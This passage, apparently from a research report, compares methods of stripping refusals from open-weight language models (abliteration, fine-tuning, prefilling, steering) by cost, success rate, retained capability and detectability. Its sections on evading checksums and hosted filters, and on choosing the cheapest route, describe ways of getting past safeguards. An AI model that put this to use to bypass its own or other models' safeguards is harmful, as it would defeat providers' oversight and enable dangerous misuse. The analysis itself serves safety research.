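|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% → 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% → 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% → 4.0% |
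| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% → 18.0% |

Removing refusal became harder in some newer models but not in others. Compared with the older model in each pair, direction-based methods left between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal in the newer one, and ARA left between 26 points less and 34 points more. ARA's developer appears to be right about OLMo, where the older methods became much less effective and ARA did not, and perhaps about Gemma. In the larger Qwen pair, ARA's effectiveness fell more than that of the older methods.

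The last column matters most here because an attacker can choose among methods. The five newer models refused between 74% and 90% of the requests before editing, and none refused more than 18% after the best edit. Choosing the best edit on the same requests used to measure it slightly overstates the attacker's success, but attackers can probably do more than Young's budget allowed. Of eight publicly available edited models that Young downloaded, four refused fewer requests than Young's best version of the same original. One edited copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, against 14.0% for Young's best, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, against 10.8%.

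Most of the differences between generations could be due to chance. Young ran each search once on the four larger pairs and twice on the small one, where the second run changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The second run also erased the 14-point ARA difference between the two small models. Only the increase for direction-based methods on OLMo exceeded this variation under both ways of estimating it. Results also depended on the choice of requests. After direction-based methods were applied to Gemma, the newer model's refusal rate was 49 points higher than the older model's on Young's malicious-code requests but 7 points lower on the public sets.

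Not all answers that weren't refusals were harmful; a second automatic judge rated about 75% of them as harmful. Nobody checked the judges against human ratings, so the absolute figures are less certain than the general pattern.

The edits reduced the models' abilities only slightly on average. Young gave 42 edited models five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. The average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points, and Young treats differences of one or two points on a single test as noise. Some individual losses were larger, such as a 13-point drop on a programming test for the older OLMo model after ARA. The public copies refused less often than their originals but scored within a point of them on average.

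Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output after the edited matrix has produced it, which restores some of the removed direction. In the toy example, doubling the first coordinate of (0.8, −0.6) gives (1.6, −0.6), whose dot product with r̂ is 0.48 instead of zero. A version of the edit that corrects for this cut refusals on Gemma-4-31B by a further 20 points but also lowered the model's average score by 21. The search tool's limit on first-token changes did not prevent this drop, and in general it did not predict how much ability a model lost.

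### Uncensored copies

Many attackers can skip the work, because other people publish the results. The largest collections are on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The counts differ by method and date:

| Count on Hugging Face | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11,598 uncensored models, out of more than 700,000 models | 2025 | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| More than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 | May 2026 | WYSU |
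| 12,360 repositories linked to the removal of safeguards | September 2026 | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found that the number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The models on its list averaged 15,461 downloads each. The most downloaded, with 20 million downloads or about 11% of the total, is the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no refusal training to remove, so the paper's definition of "uncensored" must be broad.

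Of the 12,360 repositories studied in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 3,471 contain an original uncensored model and 8,164 contain a compressed version of one. The rest contain either mixtures of models or harmful training datasets. Compression stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, so an attacker can run it with less memory and on cheaper hardware. The study also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model.

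According to a public radio report carried by WYSU (2026), abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored by other methods. The three counts are all in the thousands, but each uses a different definition, so they can't show how fast the total is growing.

Download counts don't measure attacks either, because people with no bad intentions have a reason to prefer edited models. Of Young's 42 edited models, 41 also became significantly less likely to refuse harmless requests, measured on a set of 350.

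The total matters less to a particular attacker than whether somebody has uncensored the model they want. Young found public copies with refusals removed for nine of the ten models in the study, including Qwen3.8-27B, which had been out for only a few months. Young found none for OLMo-2-32B and then published edited versions of it. This is good evidence about popular models of up to about 30 billion parameters but little evidence about the very largest.

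### What removal costs now

Lermen and colleagues' $200 figure is now dated, and newer studies mostly report time instead of money. Young's search took a median of 18 minutes on one Nvidia H200 GPU with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with ARA. For converting these times to dollars, *MAS-Guard* (2026) gives a recent rental price of $4 an hour for an older Nvidia GPU, the A100.

| Method and target | Date | Price |
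|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning, 70B Llama 2 chat | 2023 | under $200 |
| Ten examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service | 2024 | under $0.20 |
| Direction-based abliteration, 22B to 32B models | 2026 | about $1.20 (18 minutes at $4 an hour) |
| ARA, 22B to 32B models | 2026 | about $5.40 (81 minutes at $4 an hour) |
| Downloading an uncensored copy | 2026 | nothing |

The $4 rate is probably too low for an H200, a newer chip. Doubling it gives costs of $2.40 and $10.80. Like most such estimates, these leave out failed attempts and the time needed to check the result. Still, abliterating a 30B model today costs under $11, while fine-tuning a model about twice that size cost up to $200 three years ago. Because the methods and model sizes differ, the table shows how cheap removal has become but not how fast its cost fell.

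### One-off and per-query costs

Removing refusals from the weights is a one-time cost, while most decoding attacks cost little or nothing upfront but add a cost to every answer. Steering has both an upfront cost, because the attacker must first prepare an unsafe small model, and a cost per answer.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the extra computation from the number of parameters. Each of their 7B helpers is a tenth of the size of the 70B model, so two add 20% to every query. Two 1.3B helpers add only 3.7%. This is a fair approximation if computing time is proportional to model size, but it ignores the overhead of synchronizing three models.

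Let F be the price of removing the large model's refusals, f the price of removing the small model's, and c the extra cost of each steered query. The two routes cost the same after n queries, where:

n = (F − f) / c

If tuning the large model costs $200, at the 2023 price, and tuning the small one costs $5, steering saves $195 up front. If an ordinary answer from the large model costs one cent, the 20% more computation that steering needs adds $0.002 per query. Steering is therefore cheaper up to $195 / $0.002 = 97,500 queries, and fine-tuning the large model is cheaper beyond that. At 100 requests a day, someone would take more than two and a half years to reach that number.

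The result depends heavily on the price of the alternative:

| How the attacker removes the large model's refusals | F | Break-even with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at the 2023 price | $200 | 97,500 queries |
| A cheaper edit | $50 | 22,500 queries |
| A rented service, at an assumed price | $10 | 2,500 queries |
| An uncensored copy | $0 | steering is never cheaper |

Smaller helpers make steering cheaper per query but more expensive per successful answer. With 1.3B models, the extra cost falls to $0.00037 a query, and the break-even point against the $200 option rises to about 527,000 queries. But those helpers succeeded on only 74% of requests, compared with 99.2% for the 7B ones. If the attacker also pays for failed answers, each successful answer costs 1.40 cents with the 1.3B helpers and 1.21 cents with the 7B pair.

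Changing the sampler settings is simple but expensive. The version that Zhao and colleagues reproduced tried 49 settings for each request, which costs $0.49 at one cent per answer. A $200 fine-tuning job would become cheaper after about 420 requests. Prefilling is the cheapest method when the first opening works, because it adds nothing to the price of an answer. If the attacker needs ten attempts on average, it adds nine cents per request, and the $200 job becomes cheaper after about 2,200 requests.

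### Who a saving of $200 would matter to

Steering is cheaper below the break-even point of 97,500 harmful requests, which few individuals will ever reach, but it saves them at most $195. To benefit, they also need to run a 70B model. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fills most of two 80-gigabyte A100s. At $4 an hour per GPU, $195 pays for about one day of running it. Anyone with serious plans for the model will spend more than that on using it.

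For someone who wants only an hour's use, the rented GPUs cost $8 and the small model $5, so the total is about $13 with steering, compared with $208 with fine-tuning. That sixteenfold difference could matter to a person with very little money. It almost disappears if an uncensored copy exists, and it shrinks a great deal if the person can abliterate the model. Even if a 70B model took ten times as much computing as Young's ARA runs, the edit would cost $54 at the same hourly rate. The person could also download an uncensored 30B model instead, but would lose whatever extra knowledge the larger model has.

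Skill and time are probably bigger obstacles than $200. An attacker who has never trained a model might prefer a decoding attack packaged as a script. But automated abliteration tools are also public, and they produce a model that works in any standard program, whereas a steering attack needs control of the decoding loop and three models with the same vocabulary. Decoding attacks have a clearer advantage in speed. In the first hours after a release, there may be no uncensored copy, and the editing tools may not yet support the new design. For example, one abliteration toolkit that Young considered did not support Qwen3.5-4B. Prefilling works as soon as the model runs. But editing a supported model takes between 18 and 81 minutes, so this advantage is unlikely to last long for popular releases.

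A price of $200 instead of $5 would therefore seem to stop only attackers who have no free option. Such attackers may exist, but they would be people with enough hardware to run the large model and no access to the public sites that distribute the edited models.

### Models with a trillion parameters

The best cost argument for decoding attacks is that fine-tuning becomes harder as models grow. Zhao and colleagues make this argument, naming 405 billion parameters as a size at which existing attacks remain challenging. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each, so it needs at least 25 A100s, which cost $100 an hour at $4 an hour per GPU. Fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model because it has to store intermediate results to work out how to adjust the weights. The published prices for removing refusals are for models of 70 billion parameters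 or fewer, so the cost at this scale has to be estimated.

Suppose that fine-tuning takes twice as many GPUs as running the model and lasts five hours. With 50 GPUs at $4 an hour each, the job costs 50 × 5 × $4 = $1,000. This is five times Lermen and colleagues' upper bound, but only as much as running the same model for ten hours. The ten-hour figure doesn't depend on the hourly price or the model's size, because these change both costs in proportion. An attacker who can afford to run a trillion-parameter model for a working day or two can therefore afford to fine-tune it.

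Steering may also save less at this scale than the parameter counts suggest. Two 7B helpers have only 1.4% as many parameters as a trillion-parameter model, but many very large models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. If the model used 32 billion parameters per token, the helpers would add 44% to the computation. If an answer costs one cent without steering, the helpers would add $0.0044 per query, and steering would cost as much as the $1,000 job after about 226,000 queries. Steering would still be cheaper for most individuals, by at most $995.

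Suitable helpers may also be unavailable, because a developer that releases one enormous model may not release small ones that share its vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues point to methods for matching different vocabularies, but they did not test steering with them.

An attacker without a cluster can use a fine-tuning service, which keeps the large model on its own machines and charges by the amount of training text. The customer never pays to load two terabytes of weights for a private job. At $20 per million training tokens, a job of half a million tokens, which is generous for about a hundred examples, would cost $10. The 2024 result through OpenAI's service cost even less, though for a different model. If a service offers the trillion-parameter model at anything like this price, the cost argument for steering disappears. Tuning a small helper instead would save the attacker $5, and about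 1,100 steered queries at $0.0044 each would use up that saving.

This comparison assumes that a service offers the model, accepts the harmful examples and lets the customer use the result. Toh and Jain note that the provider of a fine-tuning service can detect such an attack and withdraw access. If every service refuses, the attacker must do the $1,000 job or wait for someone else to publish an uncensored copy, which anyone able to run it could then use. Abliteration may also help such an attacker. Young cites a study of 24 open models in which the ease of removing refusals varied between models but was not related to size, although trillion-parameter models could still behave differently.

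Steering is therefore cheaper at this scale for an attacker who can run the model and has a compatible pair of small models, but can't find an uncensored copy or get anyone to fine-tune the large one. Prefilling has fewer requirements, since it needs no helper models, training or extra memory. Only a free uncensored copy matches it on price, and one may take a while to appear for a trillion-parameter model.

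## How much ability the attacked model keeps

An attacker who gets past a model's refusals still needs correct answers. Decoding attacks seem to have an advantage here because they leave the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning and abliteration alter them and may damage what the model knows. The argument is that if the weights store the model's ability, a model under a decoding attack must keep all of it.

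But a model's answers depend on more than its weights. A decoding attack changes the text so far, the logits or the sampler, and any of these changes can make a capable model perform badly.

Suppose that at each step a model gives a probability of 0.999 to a token that keeps the answer correct and 0.001 to one that introduces a mistake. A 400-token answer then has a 67% chance of containing no mistakes (0.999^400). Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 cuts the odds of the correct token from 999 to 1 to about 100 to 1. Mistakes become ten times as likely at each step, and the chance of an answer with no mistakes falls to about 2%. Real models recover from some slips, so the true effect is milder, but it may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' sampler attacks got past most refusals and still received low harm ratings.

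Prefilling avoids this damage because the sampler works normally after the prefilled opening. However, the model has to continue from that opening, which can commit it to answering before it has done any reasoning. Steering mostly makes small adjustments after the first few tokens, but those adjustments come from models with less knowledge than the one being steered.

### What a success rate leaves out

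The attack success rate can't show how much ability the attacked model keeps. It measures how often a judge considers the model's answers harmful, and a wrong answer can look as harmful as a right one.

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) measured how often automatic graders notice errors in answers about chemical weapons. They had a language model plant realistic mistakes in good answers and checked whether the score dropped. A grader that counted expected technical terms caught 10.5% of the mistakes. A grader that used a strong model to compare each part of an answer with reference answers caught 50.9%.

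The term-counting grader also did poorly on real chemistry. It found about 40% of its expected terms in expert-checked published procedures for harmless compounds, the same share as in answers from Llama 3.3 70B. It found 82% in answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its terms came from answers by another Claude model, so it probably rewarded resemblance to Claude. When human experts compared pairs of answers, the grader agreed with them 75% of the time, compared with 72% for always choosing the longer answer.

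Most judges used for published decoding results are less strict than either grader, since they check only for harmful content or for missing refusal phrases.

### The jailbreak tax

One way around the problem is to test the attack on harmless questions with known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then attacked the models and marked their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, they reworded arithmetic problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals. To check whether the strange wording alone caused errors, they also wrote versions about unicorns and similar harmless things.

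They call the lost ability the jailbreak tax, a jailbreak being any method of getting past a model's refusals:

tax = (accuracy before refusal training − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before refusal training

Accuracy under attack counts only the questions the model answered, which keeps the tax separate from the success rate. The original Llama 3.1 70B solves 93.9% of the grade-school maths problems in the test. A tax of 91%, the highest in the team's detailed results, would leave it solving about 8% of the problems it answers.

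An attacker's chance of getting a correct answer is the attack's success rate multiplied by the model's accuracy under attack. If a model is 90% accurate without an attack, an attack that always succeeds but removes 80% of that accuracy yields a correct answer 18% of the time. An attack that succeeds on only 60% of requests but doesn't reduce accuracy yields a correct answer 54% of the time, although it would rank far lower by success rate.

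Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks and found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeds and how much accuracy the model loses. The largest loss came from an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. That attack got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but rewriting attacks of this type cut the model's accuracy by up to 26%. Accuracy fell only slightly when a model was fine-tuned to stop refusing or when its prompt was filled with examples of compliance. The fine-tuning result is somewhat favorable to the attack because the team trained on correct question-and-answer pairs from the forbidden subject, and an attacker who only wants to remove refusals may use much poorer data.

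None of the eight attacks was a decoding attack. Refusal training had not destroyed the underlying ability, because the best attacks recovered nearly all of it. An attack can also ruin the answers without changing the weights, since the rewriting attacks change only the prompt.

A larger study by Anthropic researchers, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. The researchers tried 28 jailbreaks, nearly all of them prompt-based, on five Claude models and five sets of science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no smaller loss in a Llama model of 405 billion parameters than in one of 8 billion.

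The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a code, which a stronger model is better at decoding, but even a strong model can't recover information lost when an attack rewrites the question. The researchers also put different amounts of effort into their attacks. Zhu and colleagues asked each question in ten ways and kept the best result for each attack, as a persistent attacker would.

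Their results suggest that prompt attacks reduce a model's accuracy largely by giving it extra work. The more text a jailbreak added, the more accuracy the model lost. Prefilling and steering give the model no code to decipher and little or no extra text to read, so they should avoid this loss. They can still reduce accuracy if they stop the model from reasoning.

### Prefilling on harmless questions

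*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* provides the most direct evidence on decoding attacks. Researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI tested 50 open-weight models from six providers with 23 kinds of prefilled opening. They prepared five variants of each kind, or 115 openings, for each of 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two automatic judges scored each answer without seeing the opening, and an attack counted as successful only if both scores were high.

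The best single kind of prefill, with five tries per request, succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the ordinary chat version of Qwen3-Next. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, it succeeded on about 32%, though trying all 23 kinds raised the rate to 75%. Some of this success comes from repeated tries, since DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests without any prefilling when each was tried 115 times.

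Like steering, the attack relied on a smaller model that somebody had already uncensored. The researchers had an abliterated copy of Google's Gemma 3 27B write the openings, and they made a few kinds of opening by altering its output with simple programs.

To measure ability, the researchers ran gpt-oss-120b and both versions of Qwen3-Next on two harmless tests, using the same kinds of opening. MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has very hard multiple-choice science questions.

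Qwen3-Next's score on MATH-500 fell little or not at all with most kinds of opening, and rose slightly with a few. The larger drops came mainly from openings with garbled or broken-up text, which also rarely got past refusals. Its score on GPQA Diamond mostly held steady but fell with some openings.

The losses on gpt-oss-120b were much larger. Like other reasoning models, it writes out its reasoning in a separate stage before the final answer, and often decides there whether to refuse. Openings placed in the reasoning stage succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with all 115 tries. Skipping that stage and prefilling the final answer raised the rate to at least 99%, but the model then had to answer without its usual reasoning. An opening tailored to the model kept the reasoning stage and still succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

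| Test of gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy without attack | Points lost | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, reasoning skipped | 96.2% | 10 to 54 | 10% to 56% |
| MATH-500, tailored opening | 96.2% | 4.8 | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond, reasoning skipped | 70.3% | 14.8 on average | 21% |
| GPQA Diamond, tailored opening | 70.3% | 4.1 | 6% |

The last column applies Nikolić and colleagues' formula to the published scores. The range in the first row covers almost all the kinds of opening. The three that best got past refusals across the large models lowered scores by 17.4, 33.9 and 37.7 points, so an attacker who chose an opening by its success rate could easily lose a third of the model's mathematical ability.

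The same weights scored 96.2% or little more than 40% on the same problems, depending on how the answer began. This is the clearest counterexample to the argument that a model keeps its ability because its weights are untouched. However, someone who understands the model's format can keep most of its ability by tailoring the opening, which the researchers report did not take much work.

Without using any attack, Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude models lose when they answer immediately instead of reasoning first. The loss averaged 25 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 point on biology questions that test recall of potentially hazardous knowledge. As a rough guide, an attack that skips reasoning should therefore lower accuracy a lot on problems with many steps and very little on facts the model has memorised.

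A model that answers algebra problems fully might still give a vague or diluted answer to a harmful request, even after a compliant opening. Accuracy on MATH-500 would not reveal this, so the loss on harmful requests could be larger than the loss shown in the table.

### Prefilled answers compared with abliterated ones

The FAR.AI researchers also compared prefilling with abliteration on the harmful requests themselves. They downloaded abliterated copies of the three models and ran each request five times without prefilling. The copies gave successful answers to 98.3% of requests for gpt-oss-120b, 91.6% for the chat version of Qwen3-Next and 78.2% for the reasoning version. These rates are close to those for prefilling with all 115 openings.

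For each request, they then picked the highest-scoring answer from each side, favouring longer ones, and asked GPT-5.2 which was clearer, more complete and more thorough. They ran each comparison in both orders because a judge may favour the answer it reads first.

| Model | Prefilled answer preferred | Abliterated answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-Next, chat version | 14.2% | 85.8% |
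| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 7.8% | 92.2% |

A tailored opening for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next raised the preference for prefilled answers to 28.5%, still well short of half.

The selection step probably favours prefilling, which makes the gpt-oss result weaker evidence for decoding attacks than it appears. For each request, the prefilled side apparently had up to 115 answers to choose from, and the abliterated side had five. If both sides produced answers of the same quality, the best of 115 would beat the best of five in 115 out of 120 cases, or 96%. The real advantage would be smaller because one set of judges chose the answers and another compared them, but a preference of 86.9% still doesn't show that prefilled answers are better on average. The two Qwen results are more convincing because abliteration won despite having fewer answers to choose from.

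gpt-oss-120b's strong result here is also odd, because the comparison used general-purpose openings, which worked on this model by skipping its reasoning stage and lowered its mathematics scores by 10 to 54 points. It probably did well because the requests needed little reasoning. The researchers describe them as mostly general questions for information, and say that they did not test highly specialised or technically complex ones. A model can write a long, well-organised answer to a general question without reasoning first.

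No one checked the facts either. The researchers relied on automatic judges, and when they inspected some answers themselves, they found a few misjudged in each direction. They expect most of the harmful answers to be largely correct because the models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That is plausible for simple facts but less so for detailed procedures, given how many planted errors Kaunismaa and colleagues' graders missed.

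### What fine-tuning takes away

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed the refusals from Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and separately on harmless data. They also abliterated all but the largest model, which was too big for their tools.

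Researchers estimated how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge by the rate at which it complies with open-ended dangerous requests. A model that answers 85% of the questions correctly and complies 5% of the time scores 0.04. If it keeps its knowledge but complies 95% of the time, it scores 0.81. The researchers call this difference the safety gap. The gap was wider for larger models, because they knew more and removing their refusals made that knowledge available.

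Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing refusals barely changed it. But on 100 harmless trivia questions, an automatic judge rated the fine-tuned models' written answers 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals', with smaller losses in the larger models. The abliterated models stayed close to the originals, which fits Young's finding that abliteration reduces ability only slightly on average.

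The two results are compatible because of how the team ran the multiple-choice test. Instead of having the model write an answer, they took whichever of the four answer letters it rated most probable as the first token. This measures what the weights encode, even in a model that would otherwise refuse. It is weak evidence of whether the model can still write a coherent page of text, which is what most attackers want. Multiplying this accuracy by the compliance rate can therefore overstate the danger of a model that fine-tuning has damaged.

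The trivia test has only 100 questions, so a gap of 10 points could be partly chance, but a gap of 30 points could not. The losses appeared with both harmful and harmless training data.

Better fine-tuning avoids most of this loss of ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b until it almost never refused unsafe requests, while keeping its scores on tests such as GPQA. They only had to adjust the training settings mildly, but they were OpenAI staff using the company's own training system. A beginner with 51 examples is more likely to get something like the damaged Llama models.

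### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can also teach a model skills that changes to decoding cannot, although steering can transfer a little skill from the small models if one of them has had special training. The question is how much a realistic attacker would gain.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The trained model improved substantially on many biology tests. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model exceeded the human expert baseline. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that weakness.

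The team attributes most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. A decoding attack can also remove refusals, and an attacker can connect a browser without changing the model's weights. So less of the gain required fine-tuning than the rise in scores suggests, although the team did train the model to use the browser better.

The hacking results support this reading. The released model never refused the team's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped, and training raised the score on professional-level competition problems only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, the model solved nothing without hints, before or after training. Most of its failures came from weaknesses such as poor time management, which the specialised training did not fix.

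OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" danger level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, and the researchers admit they may not have drawn out its full capabilities. Both findings concern a model from August 2025 that had already been extensively trained. A model with more room to improve could gain more from fine-tuning. Kaunismaa and colleagues, for example, found that fine-tuning an open 70B model closed about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model on their chemistry tasks.

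### Which route keeps more for which task

When a request needs only recall, decoding attacks and weight changes produce answers of similar quality. Removing refusals by changing the weights leaves stored knowledge almost intact, so an attacker who wants memorised facts gains no quality by avoiding weight changes. Using a crude opening for the response to skip the reasoning stage also loses little quality, because these requests don't need reasoning.

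Abliteration is the more reliable way to preserve a model's ability on problems with many steps. It leaves the reasoning stage in place, usually lowers scores by a few points at most, and doesn't require the attacker to study how the model formats its reasoning. Prefilling can preserve nearly as much ability, but the attacker needs either a model like Qwen3-Next, which reasons well after almost any opening, or a tailored opening for a model like gpt-oss-120b. Careful fine-tuning also preserves reasoning, but quick fine-tuning of a small model may not.

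Long written answers are harder to judge. Abliteration did better on both versions of Qwen3-Next. It did worse on gpt-oss-120b, but that result is unreliable because the selection was uneven. Judging by Zhao and colleagues' harm scores, steering may also do well on a large model, but those scores rate how harmful an answer reads, not whether it is correct.

If the model lacks a skill, only fine-tuning can add it, and Wallace and colleagues' results suggest that doing so takes expertise and money that most attackers don't have.

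The evidence is thinnest for tasks in which a model acts on its own over many steps, such as searching a network or running software. The model writes a new response after each step and can refuse in any of them. A decoding attack therefore has to work every time, while an abliterated model needs no further help. If an attack succeeded independently on 95% of responses, it would work on 20 in a row only 36% of the time. Retries would improve those odds, and a model that has already complied several times may be less inclined to refuse. The closest measurement is a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, in which some of their jailbreaks cut performance on one such task by an average of 40%. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, so the loss came from the burden of the attacks, not refusals.

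## Who could notice the attack, and where only decoding can be changed

Decoding attacks leave the weights unchanged, which makes them harder to notice than fine-tuning only for someone who would have examined the weights. The operators of a download site can see which files people download, and a company that hosts a model can read every request. When someone runs a model on a home computer, only that person sees what happens.

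### What a check of the weights can establish

The usual integrity check is a checksum, a short string computed from a file with a standard formula. If a developer publishes one for each weight file, anyone can compare it with the checksum of their own copy. Fine-tuning and abliteration change the numbers in the file, so the checksums no longer match. They still match after prefilling, logit steering or a change of sampler settings, because these attacks change only how the program runs the model.

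A model can be modified even if its files match the developer's. LoRA training produces small matrices that can sit in a separate file, which the program combines with the original weights when it loads them. Someone can also subtract the refusal direction while the model runs. Both methods leave the developer's files intact, so they pass the check, as decoding attacks do. A mismatch is not proof of tampering, because compressing a model also changes its stored numbers.

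Uncensored copies are easier to spot than decoding attacks because their publishers want people to find them. Researchers have counted thousands on public hubs, which can remove them. Code for decoding attacks is often public too, including that of Zhao and colleagues, but no one can tell from the code who is using it or on which model.

### A person running the model at home

Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on ordinary computers, so, as Gomes notes, their use isn't subject to the monitoring that cloud services allow. Nobody but the user sees the request, the decoder or the answer. Being hard to notice gives a decoding attack no advantage here, because running an uncensored copy of the model is just as private.

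The methods leave slightly different evidence, which would matter only if someone investigated later. A hub may have a record of an uncensored model's download, and the file would be on the person's computer, whereas someone who used prefilling would have the ordinary model and a short script. Steering with a fine-tuned or uncensored helper model also leaves a suspicious file. Having an edited model is weak evidence of intent, because many people want one for harmless reasons. Saved requests and answers would be far more incriminating, and they look the same whichever method produced them.

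An employer can see more of what happens on its computers than a household can. The security software company Splunk publishes a rule, off by default, that detects language-model files appearing on monitored Windows machines. Every method of running a model locally requires such files.

Regulators see little of either route. Gomes notes that under European Union guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and that removing safeguards takes too little computing to qualify. Gomes also reviews a proposal for AI chips to keep verifiable logs of training runs. These logs would record fine-tuning but not a decoding attack. They would also miss abliteration, which involves no training, and the use of a downloaded copy.

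### A user of a hosted open-weight model

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines and sells access, customers can't edit the weights, so a decoding attack has to use the controls the company offers. The company may let customers prefill the answer, see the probabilities of the most likely tokens, or adjust the logits of tokens they choose.

Prefilling is the most useful of these to an attacker because it works on its own. Logit adjustments on hosted models usually apply the same change at every position, so they can't reproduce Zhang and colleagues' attack, which forced particular words at particular points.

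Steering needs the large model's probabilities at every step, and the attacker must choose each token before the model continues. Zhao and colleagues call their attack on closed models "theoretically feasible but unverified" and leave it to future work. They note that it depends on access to logits and suggest that other techniques could recover hidden ones, but they did not test this. Even if a host exposed everything the attack needs, the attacker would probably have to send a separate request for each token. A 400-token answer would take 400 requests, each resending the partial answer so far, for a total of about 80,000 resent tokens. The host would have a record of this unusual pattern.

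Hosted controls add almost no protection for a 30-billion-parameter model, since an attacker can run an uncensored copy privately. They matter more for a trillion-parameter model, because renting enough GPUs to run one costs about $100 an hour at the prices used earlier, and the same money buys 10,000 hosted answers at one cent each. A customer who can prefill the hosted model gets its abilities without renting hardware or preparing an edited copy. The relevant alternative for this customer is rewording the request, not fine-tuning, and strong models can keep most of their accuracy when jailbroken that way. So the decoding attack adds risk only to the extent that it beats the best available prompt, and that advantage is larger where prompts mostly fail.

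The host, however, can read the whole exchange. A prefilled opening arrives as part of the request, so the host can screen it along with the question and answer, using a filter the customer can't switch off. If customers can see the model's reasoning, the filter has to cover that too. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* reports that several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, typically wrote the harmful material in the reasoning stage and often refused in the final answer. A host that screened only the final answer would often record a refusal and miss the harmful material.

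Repeated attempts also make a customer whom the host monitors more likely to be caught. If a filter has an independent 2% chance of flagging each harmful request, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one in 100. The company can then review the account's history if it has kept the records. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that its closed model Claude Fable 5.1 requires 30 days of data retention unless the company authorises an exception. Its service also checks whether someone has altered the earlier conversation before sending the model's past reasoning back, and rejects altered requests from accounts created since 31 August 2026. Providers do catch misuse. For example, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI-assisted workflow rebuilt its tools when security products detected them. A developer has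 no comparable way to monitor the use of a model that people have downloaded.

The model itself might help detect prefilling. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could recognize text that someone else had inserted into their side of a conversation. When prompted to report such insertions, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of those that contradicted choices it made consistently, with no false alarms. The test used questions about preferences, so the rates for harmful requests could be quite different.

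### Which providers still offer these controls

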